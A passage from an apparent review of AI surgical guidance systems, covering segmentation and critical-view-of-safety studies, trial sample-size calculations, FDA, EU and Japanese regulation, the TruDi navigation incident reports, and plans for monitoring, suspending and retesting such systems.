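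*Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* gives the fullest recent account of live use. It describes a system that outlines 11 kinds of instruments and supplies and seven organs during keyhole removal of all or part of the stomach for cancer. The researchers built and tested it with 18 videos from four Chinese hospitals. One hospital supplied 15, ten for training and five for internal testing, and the other three supplied one each for external testing.

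The external test used 721 frames with 6,685 labelled objects. The system's mean average precision was 0.836, counting an outline as correct if its IoU with the surgeons' label was at least 0.5. Its overall scores were slightly higher than in the internal test, but three patients are too few to show that it works equally well everywhere. Precision also varied widely between types of object.

| Object | Precision, external test | Recall, external test |
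|---|---|---|
| Needle holder | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Ultrasonic scalpel | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Liver | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Colon | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Pancreas | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Omentum (a fatty sheet that hangs from the stomach) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The scores for organs matter more than those for instruments, because surgeons can recognise instruments without help. Almost four in ten of the AI's outlines of the colon and pancreas were wrong by this measure.

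The team then used the system in 15 consecutive operations. A laptop analysed the video and displayed the outlines on an extra monitor, and surgeons could choose which structures to show. Processing took an average of 31.8 ms per frame (standard deviation 10.7 ms), excluding delays in the camera, capture device and monitor. At 25 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 40 ms. If the processing times were normally distributed, about a fifth of frames would have taken longer than that. No surgeon reported a noticeable delay.

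After each operation, the chief surgeon filled in two questionnaires. The average score for mental and physical workload was 26.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and the average for ease of use was 78.3 out of 100. The researchers concluded that the system didn't substantially increase the surgeon's workload, but they can't know this because nobody filled in the workload questionnaire after operations without the system.

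The lack of a comparison group also makes the safety results hard to interpret. Two of the 15 patients had complications, a wound infection and bleeding in the abdomen, and both recovered without another operation. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 40%. The paper cites a Dutch audit in which 28.5% of patients had complications after this kind of surgery. That figure falls within the interval, so the results are compatible with the system making operations much safer, somewhat more dangerous, or no different.

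One case deserves more attention than the scores. The researchers describe a patient with dense scarring in whom the surgeon couldn't reliably see the edge of the colon on the ordinary monitor. The system outlined the colon, and the surgeon divided the tissue beside it. The researchers say the system's occasional mistakes did no harm because surgeons made their own visual assessment and used the outlines only as confirmation, but in this case no independent visual check was available. The system had also often been wrong about the colon in the external test. The operation went well, but that doesn't show that relying on the outline was safe. Under the criteria at the start of this section, the team would have had to stop and find out how accurate the outline was.

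### When software and surgeon agree on the critical view

Other live studies have tested software that checks whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. Cosma and colleagues describe one by Leifman and colleagues (2024), who trained a network on 700 videos and ran it during 40 planned gallbladder removals. The surgeons reported achieving the view in 34 operations and failing in six. The software confirmed 33 of the 34 and none of the six, so its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 100%.

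The second figure comes from six operations. To find the lowest specificity reasonably compatible with six correct answers out of six, solve for the value *p* at which this result would still occur 2.5% of the time:

*p*⁶ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.54

The 95% confidence interval for specificity therefore runs from 54% to 100%. Software that wrongly confirmed the view in almost half of failed cases could have produced this result. The interval for sensitivity, from 85% to 99.9%, is narrower because it comes from 34 operations rather than six. To raise the lower limit for specificity to 95%, the software would need to be right in all of 72 failed cases. At six failures per 40 operations, collecting 72 would take about 480 operations.

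The six failures may also have been easy for the model to identify. O'Keeffe says that inflammation or distorted anatomy prevented the view in these cases, and a model could learn to recognise an inflamed gallbladder without learning to judge whether the three criteria have been met. The harder test is an operation that looks clean but in which the surgeon has stopped dissecting slightly too early.

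A bigger problem is that the study used the operating surgeon's own judgement as the reference. The software is meant to catch surgeons who wrongly believe they have achieved the view, but this study would have counted each such catch as an error. The surgeons reported achieving the view in 85% of operations, while the video audits cited earlier found it in 9% to 16%. Easier patients and more careful surgeons may partly explain the gap, but some of the 34 reported views were probably incomplete.

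Suppose a panel of blinded experts had accepted only 20 of those 34. The panel would count 20 failures (the 14 it rejected plus the original six), and the software would have confirmed at least 13 of them. Its specificity would be at most 7 out of 20, or 35%. This hypothetical example shows how software can score very well on agreement with the surgeon while repeating the surgeon's mistakes.

Blinded experts don't solve the problem if every case is a success. In another series of 40 planned operations, by Petracchi and colleagues, the software detected the view every time and three blinded surgeons agreed every time. A program that always answered "achieved" would have done equally well. In a study of 50 children's operations, software that assessed the view remotely agreed fully with the surgeons, according to AlphaGalileo's *Virtual eyes in the operating room*. The significance of that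 agreement also depends on how many of the 50 views were inadequate.

### Comparing operations before and after

SurgSmart is the only system in the review by Cosma and colleagues with results from ordinary practice. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) describes how its developers trained and tested it on 377 videos from 17 hospitals, then installed it in the operating rooms of three hospitals and followed the results from May to October 2024. SurgSmart's accuracy on the three criteria for the critical view was 91%, 86% and 73%.

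Luck is unlikely to explain why 15 of the 18 surgeons scored higher. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, at least 15 would have improved only about 0.4% of the time. Surgeons who know that someone is scoring their videos may dissect more carefully whatever the software shows them. They may also have improved with practice, or because the project reminded them of the criteria. A control group of surgeons whose videos were scored in the same way, but who never saw the software's output, would have separated these effects from the effect of the display.

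The approved product Eureka α raises the same difficulty in hernia surgery. Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence is useful*, compared 54 keyhole hernia repairs that used its live display with 454 earlier ones at the same Japanese hospital. Operations with the display took 38.6 minutes on average, ten minutes less than those without it. The difference remained after the researchers matched 53 patients from each group on age, weight, type of hernia and other characteristics. Two patients in each matched group had complications.

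Matching can't rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, which the researchers acknowledge: the surgeon may have improved with practice. One surgeon did all the operations, and all those without the display came first. They went back to February 2020, so the surgeon had more than five years of extra practice by the time the display arrived in May 2025. A comparison with only the last 50 or so operations before the change would have been more convincing, because much of the improvement from practice would already have happened. With 53 patients per group, the complication rate in either group could also be as high as 13%.

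### Randomised trials

Randomisation controls for the effects of practice, because guided and unguided operations take place over the same period. Randomised trials are further along in bowel surgery than in gallbladder surgery. The protocol *Exploring the impact of an artificial intelligence-based intraoperative image navigation system* describes ImNavi, a multicentre trial of laparoscopic operations with and without AI guidance. Kitaguchi, Kosugi and colleagues (2025) appear to report its results in *A multicentre randomized controlled trial exploring the clinical usefulness*. The stomach-surgery paper cites their trial as evidence that surgeons identified vital structures sooner with guidance when removing the left side of the bowel.

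That improves on studies without a comparison group, but finding a structure sooner doesn't necessarily mean injuring it less often. The stomach-surgery paper also cites SurgFlow as evidence of a similar gain in gallbladder removal. SurgFlow can't have shown this because no surgeon saw its output.

Some other randomised studies could be mistaken for trials of live guidance, but did not test it. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested coaching. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (Ryu, Kamada and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch recorded operations with or without AI markings. Three of the five recordings showed real injuries, including some that the original surgeons had missed. Such recordings test recognition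 better than clips of uneventful surgery, but they can't show whether the markings would have prevented the injuries, which had already happened. The Keio University experiment with trainees also used recordings.

Investigators planning a live trial have to decide whether to randomise patients or whole hospitals. Randomising patients gives the most statistical power, but surgeons who have used the overlay may look for the same landmarks when operating without it, which makes the groups more alike. Randomising hospitals avoids this but requires a larger trial, because patients at one hospital tend to have similar results. Surgeons will always know whether the overlay is on, but the people who judge the outcome don't have to, provided that the hospital keeps overlay-free video of every operation.

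A trial's result also depends on what the AI is compared with. O'Keeffe considers fluorescent dye the best-validated way to show the bile ducts clearly in a remote hospital. An overlay that improves on ordinary video might add nothing where surgeons already use dye, so a trial could include one group with dye alone and another with dye and AI.

### How large a trial of bile duct injury has to be

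Suppose that surgeons cause a bile duct injury in 0.3% of operations and that guidance halves this to 0.15%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.003 and *p*₂ is 0.0015, so *n* is about 15,660 and the trial needs more than 31,000 patients. Fifty hospitals that each removed 300 gallbladders a year would take about two years to enrol them. The result would depend on around 70 injuries, 47 in one group and 23 in the other.

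The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Injury rate without guidance | With guidance | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 11,730 |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | 15,660 |
| 0.3% | 0.2% | 39,140 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,050 |
| 0.3% | 0.24% | 117,410 |

The 0.4% in the first row is the rate in Japan's national database, which Endo and colleagues say has not fallen in ten years. The 0.1% is one review's figure for major injuries in planned operations, where researchers have mostly tested these systems. A trial in the easiest patients would therefore need three times as many patients as in the main calculation. Emergency operations carry more risk, so a trial of them could be smaller, but developers would first have to show that the model works on inflamed tissue.

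The assumption that guidance would halve the injury rate is also optimistic. If the system withheld guidance in a fifth of the operations assigned to it and had no effect in those, the rate in the guided group would be 0.18% instead of 0.15%, and the trial would need about 26,100 patients per group. Excluding those operations from the analysis would make the trial smaller but the comparison unfair, because they would tend to be the difficult ones.

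An independent committee should watch the injuries as they accumulate. In the first 5,000 guided operations, a rate of 0.3% would produce 15 injuries on average. Chance alone would produce 25 or more only about 1% of the time, so 25 would be a reasonable point to pause the trial. The committee should also compare the two groups, in case the hospitals have more difficult cases than expected.

### Outcomes that arrive sooner

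Most researchers will look for an intermediate outcome that is more common than injury and should lead to fewer injuries. The critical view of safety is the obvious candidate. If blinded reviewers found that surgeons achieved it in 15% of unguided operations and 30% of guided ones, a trial would need about 118 patients per group instead of 15,660.

The saving is worthwhile only if the intermediate outcome predicts the real one, and Burns and colleagues' review found no good evidence that it does. Any link could also weaken once software rewards the view directly. A surgeon might keep dissecting an inflamed gallbladder to get the software to mark the last criterion as met, when it would be safer to stop and remove only part of the gallbladder.

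Colonoscopy shows that a gain in an intermediate outcome can be less useful than it first appears. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients see fewer of them later develop bowel cancer, so developers reasonably hoped that better detection would prevent cancers. Early trials were encouraging. In *Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates*, Wang, Berzin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,058 patients in China and found at least one adenoma in 29% of those examined with AI, compared with 20% of those examined without it. But most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and the difference in larger ones was not statistically significant.

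In *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias*, Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues (2023) report a Spanish trial of 3,213 people with positive stool tests. Doctors found advanced growths or cancer in 34.8% of patients with AI and 34.6% without it. Neither trial followed patients long enough to count later cancers, so a benefit remains possible. It would probably be smaller than the rise in detection suggests, because the additional growths found with AI are mostly those least likely to become dangerous.

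AI can also help patients by sparing them treatment. BJS Academy's *Safety of artificial intelligence-assisted optical diagnosis for leaving colorectal polyps in situ* (2026) summarises a trial of 875 patients in which doctors either removed every polyp or used AI to decide which ones to leave. They detected adenomas in 46.5% of patients when they removed every polyp and 44.7% when they used AI, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for "no worse". Adenoma detection suits the question better, since the worry was that leaving polyps would mean missing adenomas, but it doesn't show what happens to the polyps left behind.

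The same pattern could occur in gallbladder surgery. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 operations, 900 are easy and carry a 0.1% risk of injury, while 100 are hard and carry a 2% risk. An overlay raises the share of easy operations with a complete critical view from 50% to 80%, but the share of hard ones stays at 10%. The overall share rises from 46% to 73%, which would look like a large improvement in a trial. Yet about two of the 2.9 expected injuries occur in the hard operations, where the overlay hasn't improved the view. Researchers should therefore report intermediate outcomes by difficulty and include some closer to the injury itself, such as dissection on the wrong side of a landmark or a clip placed on the wrong duct and then removed.

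### Going into wider use

A 31,000-patient trial would be hard to require before any hospital may use an overlay, because it would take years and the manufacturer would probably want to replace the model before the trial ended. But an overlay that spreads without a comparison group may never get one, because hospitals that have bought it will be reluctant to switch it off for half their patients.

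A stepped-wedge trial is a reasonable compromise, which Cosma and colleagues suggest as one option. All the hospitals start without the overlay, and groups switch it on at fixed dates in random order. Every hospital eventually gets the system, but between the first and last dates some are using it and others are not, so researchers can separate its effect from general improvement over time. Linking the operations to patient registries would pick up injuries that the surgeon didn't notice.

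How much evidence to demand first should depend, like the error limits, on how close the output comes to an irreversible cut. Accuracy tests may be enough for a tool that only finds video clips for later review. An overlay that surgeons consult while dissecting near the main bile duct should at least have passed a large silent run and a randomised trial with blinded review of the videos. Even that evidence would be too little for a signal that told surgeons it was safe to cut, because a trial of a few hundred patients could miss a small rise in injuries.

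## Authorisation, incident reports and monitoring in use

A guidance system usually needs a regulator's authorisation before hospitals can use it routinely, but authorisation rarely means that anyone has shown that the system benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths, complications or readmissions.

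### What US authorisation establishes

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. Premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, instead requires proof of safety and effectiveness that doesn't rest on comparison with another device, as FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains. A 510(k) application may include clinical data, but many rely on laboratory tests.

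The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate. FDA creates a new device type and sets "special controls", which every later device of that type must also meet. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) describes a recent example, software that analyses video from a swallowed capsule camera. Its special controls address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks. TESSA, the knee overlay, also took the De Novo route, as Becker's Spine Review reported. A competitor could now use TESSA as its predicate, so the controls FDA set for TESSA may shape later overlays.

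Few surgical AI devices have been authorised through either route. Reinke and colleagues counted only six from FDA's general and plastic surgery panel as of 2025. Their count leaves out some surgical products, because FDA assigns systems for the sinuses or joints to other panels.

### The accuracy evidence for one navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System uses a magnetic field to locate the tip of an instrument during sinus and skull-base surgery, and shows surgeons its position on a CT or MRI scan. The FDA cleared version 2 in January 2020 and version 3 in July 2023, and Innolitics reproduces the public summaries for both.

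| | Predicate for version 2 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the test bench | 0.55 mm | 0.55 mm | 0.55 mm |
| Error in simulated use | 0.63 mm | 1.1 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Position updates per second | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The error in simulated use almost doubled over two clearances but stayed within the 2 mm specification. This may be because the tests changed or because the skull-base sites added in version 2 are harder to navigate. Version 2 also had a second predicate, from another manufacturer, with an error of 1.79 mm. A comparative standard can allow accuracy to fall a little with each version, so hospitals should compare a new version with their own requirements as well as with the previous version.

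Neither clearance relied on clinical data. The manufacturer checked the tracked positions against those of a precise robot and rehearsed the whole procedure. For version 2, it also used cadavers. Errors tend to be larger in patients, as the earlier comparisons of navigation systems showed.

The version 3 summary lists a latency test but gives no result. At ten updates a second, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 2 mm between updates, which equals the maximum error the accuracy specification allows.

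TruDi gained its AI features in 2021, between the two clearances. The version 3 summary mentions manual editing of segmentations and a three-dimensional view of the path to a target, but not machine learning. It reports how accurately TruDi locates an instrument, but not how accurately it segments anatomy or plots paths.

Version 3 went through a "Special" 510(k), a faster route for changes to a manufacturer's own device. FDA took 28 days to decide, according to the database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*.

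### Planned software changes

A manufacturer that expects to update its model can ask FDA to authorise the changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains. FDA issued its current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

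For the invented gallbladder overlay, a plan might cover support for a third camera model. The plan would require the manufacturer to fix every threshold before testing the overlay on new operations filmed with that camera, and to release the update only if it met every limit on the requirement sheet. A change from "check anatomy" to "safe to cut" would not belong in the plan, because it would alter the intended use.

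The plan's weak point is its pass mark, because setting it too low can let a worse model reach hospitals without another review. Hospitals should therefore ask for the plan's test limits before they accept automatic updates.

FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027.

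### European and Japanese rules

The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, classifies software by the harm that could follow from decisions based on it. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A cut bile duct often requires another operation and sometimes causes lasting damage, so an overlay that guides surgery near the duct belongs in at least class IIb and could reasonably be placed in class III.

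For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The manufacturer must also prepare a clinical evaluation of the device's safety, performance and benefit, and keep it up to date. This evaluation may use data from an equivalent device, so it doesn't guarantee that the product itself has been through a trial.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, manage risks, check the quality of their data, build in automatic logs and monitor the system after release. They must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but the Act sets no figure. Like the FDA, the Act allows changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

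These duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2028 at the earliest. Until then, surgical guidance still has to meet the device regulation.

Japan has a product category for surgical image-recognition software, which includes Eureka α and EIRL Surgery LC. Japanese manufacturers can ask the regulator to confirm a plan for later changes, under a scheme called IDATEN. Approval in Japan doesn't establish that a product prevents injuries, and the hernia study of Eureka α was too small to show whether it does.

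### The TruDi case

In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added two machine-learning features to TruDi. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* calls them TruSeg and TruPath. The software labels parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

Reuters investigated what followed in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), carried by Tuoi Tre News. FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to those reports, at least ten people were hurt between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the cases allegedly involved TruDi showing instruments in the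 wrong place. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, had operated on both. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and ignored the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems. Reuters couldn't verify these claims because a court order restricts access to the supporting documents. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent was measuring.

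Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any of the alleged injuries. Both lawsuits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

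FDA's recall records show that TruDi could show an instrument in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2021, soon after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments because they were incorrectly calibrated. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* lists damage to the carotid artery as a possible result. Some of the later reports could therefore concern faulty instruments.

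A second recall, in September 2023, did involve software. One version could make TruDi show the tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and the quantity as 141. Acclarent told hospitals not to use the curette with TruDi until they had installed a corrected version. FDA lists the recall as open. The record doesn't attribute the fault to AI.

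TruDi's design also gives some reason to doubt that the AI was responsible. Magnetic tracking and registration determine where the instrument appears, while the AI features label anatomy and plan paths. If the tip position is wrong, the first things to suspect are therefore tracking, registration and calibration. The AI still can't be ruled out, because a wrong label or path could also mislead the surgeon, and the update that introduced the AI might have affected other parts of the software. To find the cause, investigators would need the software version, the tracking logs and a record of whether the AI features were on.

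### Why report counts can't give an injury rate

Reports rose roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 a year before the AI change to about 25 a year afterwards. Nobody can calculate a rate of reports per operation without knowing how many operations used TruDi. The table shows two hypothetical examples.

| | Before AI | After AI, use grew tenfold | After AI, use doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
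| Reports a year | 2.7 | 25 | 25 |
| Reports per 1,000 operations | 2.7 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

In the first case the rate of reports hardly changed, and in the second it more than quadrupled. Even if the true number of operations were known, it would give only the rate of reports, not the rate of injuries, because some injuries go unreported and some incidents produce several reports. Publicity can also increase the number of reports. Law firms advertise for patients, as Morgan & Morgan does in *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, and a patient who learns that a device may have caused an old injury may then report it.

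The same limits apply to the wider figures. According to Tuoi Tre News, there were at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. These 115 reports, about 8% of the total, don't show how many incidents AI caused, because some software faults have nothing to do with AI and a surgeon may not realise that an AI error contributed to an injury.

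A sudden rise in reports is still a good reason to investigate. With TruDi, the useful next step would have been to compare error rates per operation for each software version, with the AI features on and off.

### The 182 recalls

Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came less than a year after authorisation. According to Reuters, this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Reuters doesn't report how many of the 60 devices were surgical, so the result can't be used to estimate how often surgical guidance fails.

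Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that appeared quickly in use. But early recalls could also be common partly because many of the devices are new. The number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, and a device on sale for a year can't yet have had a late recall. A recall doesn't always mean that hospitals return the product or that anyone was hurt. In the 2023 TruDi recall, hospitals kept their curettes and waited for a software update.

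Hospitals have another reason to do their own checks. FDA insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's key units were laid off or left in early 2025. The US health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards.

### What to monitor

A model can become less accurate without any change to its software, for example when the hospital buys a new camera, surgeons adopt a different technique, or more patients arrive with inflamed gallbladders. This is called performance drift. Conditions in the hospital may also differ from those in testing from the first day of use. Reinke and colleagues describe a Google system for detecting eye disease that was accurate on stored images but less usable in clinics, partly because of the conditions in which staff took the pictures.

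The plan below is for the invented gallbladder overlay. The limits are illustrative and build on the earlier requirement sheet.

| Measure | What to record | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Share of dissection time with smoke, blur or abnormal colour | The share rises by half from the hospital's starting level |
| Delay | Median, 99th percentile and maximum age of outlines when they appear | The 99th percentile reaches 100 ms in any operation |
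| Downtime | Time without guidance, split into abstentions, crashes and lost video | Any crash, or "no guidance" for more than 20% of dissection time |
| Alerts | Marks per operation, and how many reviewers judge needless | More than two needless marks per operation on average |
| Overrides | Each time a surgeon hides the overlay or dismisses a mark, and why | The rate doubles or falls close to zero |
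| Expert review | Missed hazards in 50 randomly chosen operations a month, across all hospitals | Any missed hazard |
| Near misses | For example, a clip placed on the wrong duct and then removed | Every case |
| Injuries | Bile duct injuries found during surgery or follow-up | Every case |

The system should log every operation automatically, including uneventful ones. This provides the total number of operations, which is missing from the TruDi reports. The log should also include the software version, camera model and difficulty grade, because average performance can remain stable while performance declines in one group of operations.

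A change in how often surgeons override the system is hard to interpret on its own. More overrides may mean that the model is getting worse or that surgeons find the display annoying, while fewer may mean that the model has improved or that surgeons have stopped questioning it. Reviewers should watch a sample of overrides and decide whether the surgeon or the system was right in each case.

The expert review has to include operations without alerts or complaints, because a missed hazard produces no alert to review. Reviewers should mark the plain video before they see the overlay. They can also review every near miss, but should calculate the error rate only from a random sample of operations, because including all the near misses would inflate it.

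Even a careful review can take months to detect drift. Suppose the manufacturer suspends guidance when reviewers find missed hazards in at least three of the 50 operations sampled in a month.

| True rate of missed hazards | Chance of reaching three in a month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the limit) | 1.4% | 72 months |
| 3% | 19% | 5 months |
| 5% | 46% | 2 months |
| 10% | 89% | 1 month |

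If the rate tripled to 3% and 50 hospitals each removed 300 gallbladders a year, the overlay would miss hazards in about 200 operations before the review triggered a suspension. A larger sample would shorten the wait but take more of the surgeons' time. Adding up the results over six months would help detect slow drift. Image quality and abstentions are less direct measures of safety, but the system can record them in every operation and show a sudden change within days.

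Injuries are too rare for one hospital to judge the AI guidance by its own injury rate. If injuries occur in 0.3% of operations, a hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year would expect about one injury a year, and would have two or more in 23% of years by chance. Each hospital should therefore investigate every injury, while the manufacturer compares rates across all hospitals. Follow-up needs to continue after discharge because surgeons often don't notice the injury during the operation.

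Manufacturers that monitor their systems internally must still report incidents as the law requires. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The EU device regulation usually allows 15 days for a serious incident, and less for deaths and serious threats to public health.

### When to suspend guidance

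The manufacturer and hospitals should agree before release on what would trigger a suspension, because a popular product is harder to switch off once people start arguing about whether an error was serious. The scope of a suspension should match the likely extent of the problem.

| Trigger | Suspend | Before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| An outline stays on screen after it is 200 ms old, or the surgeon suspects a fault | For the rest of that operation | An engineer finds the fault and tests the system |
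| The overlay crashes in two operations within a month | At that hospital | The system completes 20 operations in silent running without a crash |
| A wrong or missing outline may have contributed to an injury or near miss | At that hospital, and everywhere if other sites could have the same fault | Independent surgeons and engineers review the video and logs |
| Reviewers find three operations with missed hazards in the monthly sample | Everywhere | The manufacturer finds the cause and the system meets the original limits again |
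| The pooled injury rate passes a limit fixed in advance | Everywhere | An independent committee compares the injuries with the mix of patients |

Any surgeon should be able to suspend guidance for an operation without asking permission. One named person at each hospital needs the authority to switch it off throughout that hospital, and the manufacturer needs a way to notify every hospital the same day. Suspension is relatively safe because the team can return to the plain camera view. But if the overlay prevents injuries, patients lose that protection while it is off, so the manufacturer should investigate quickly rather than leave the system off indefinitely.

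### Retesting after a change

The right test depends on which part of the system has changed.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Camera model | Measure the whole delay, then repeat the accuracy test on operations filmed with the new camera |
| Camera colour or sharpness settings | Film the same test objects with the old and new settings, then run silently for 30 operations |
| Computer, capture device or operating system | Measure delay over full-length operations and repeat the power-cut test |
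| Model or threshold | Run the old and new versions on the same recordings, then run the new one silently on live cases |
| Display colours, sounds or wording | Repeat the tests with surgeons, including wrong and missing outlines |

Old recordings are useful for testing a new model because the old and new models can analyse the same operations. The recordings contain only the old camera's images, so they can't show how a model will handle a new camera. After a small settings change, running the model silently during thirty operations is enough to reveal a gross failure, but even if it misses no hazards, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. If the test images differ clearly from those taken with the old settings, the hospital should treat the new settings as a new camera.

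A manufacturer that tests every update on the same recordings will gradually choose models that suit those recordings. It should keep some recordings hidden from the developers and add new ones regularly. It should also compare the old and new versions' errors patient by patient. If an update fixes ten missed ducts but misses ten that the old version found, the average score stays the same, but surgeons who have learned where the old version fails will be unprepared for the new errors.
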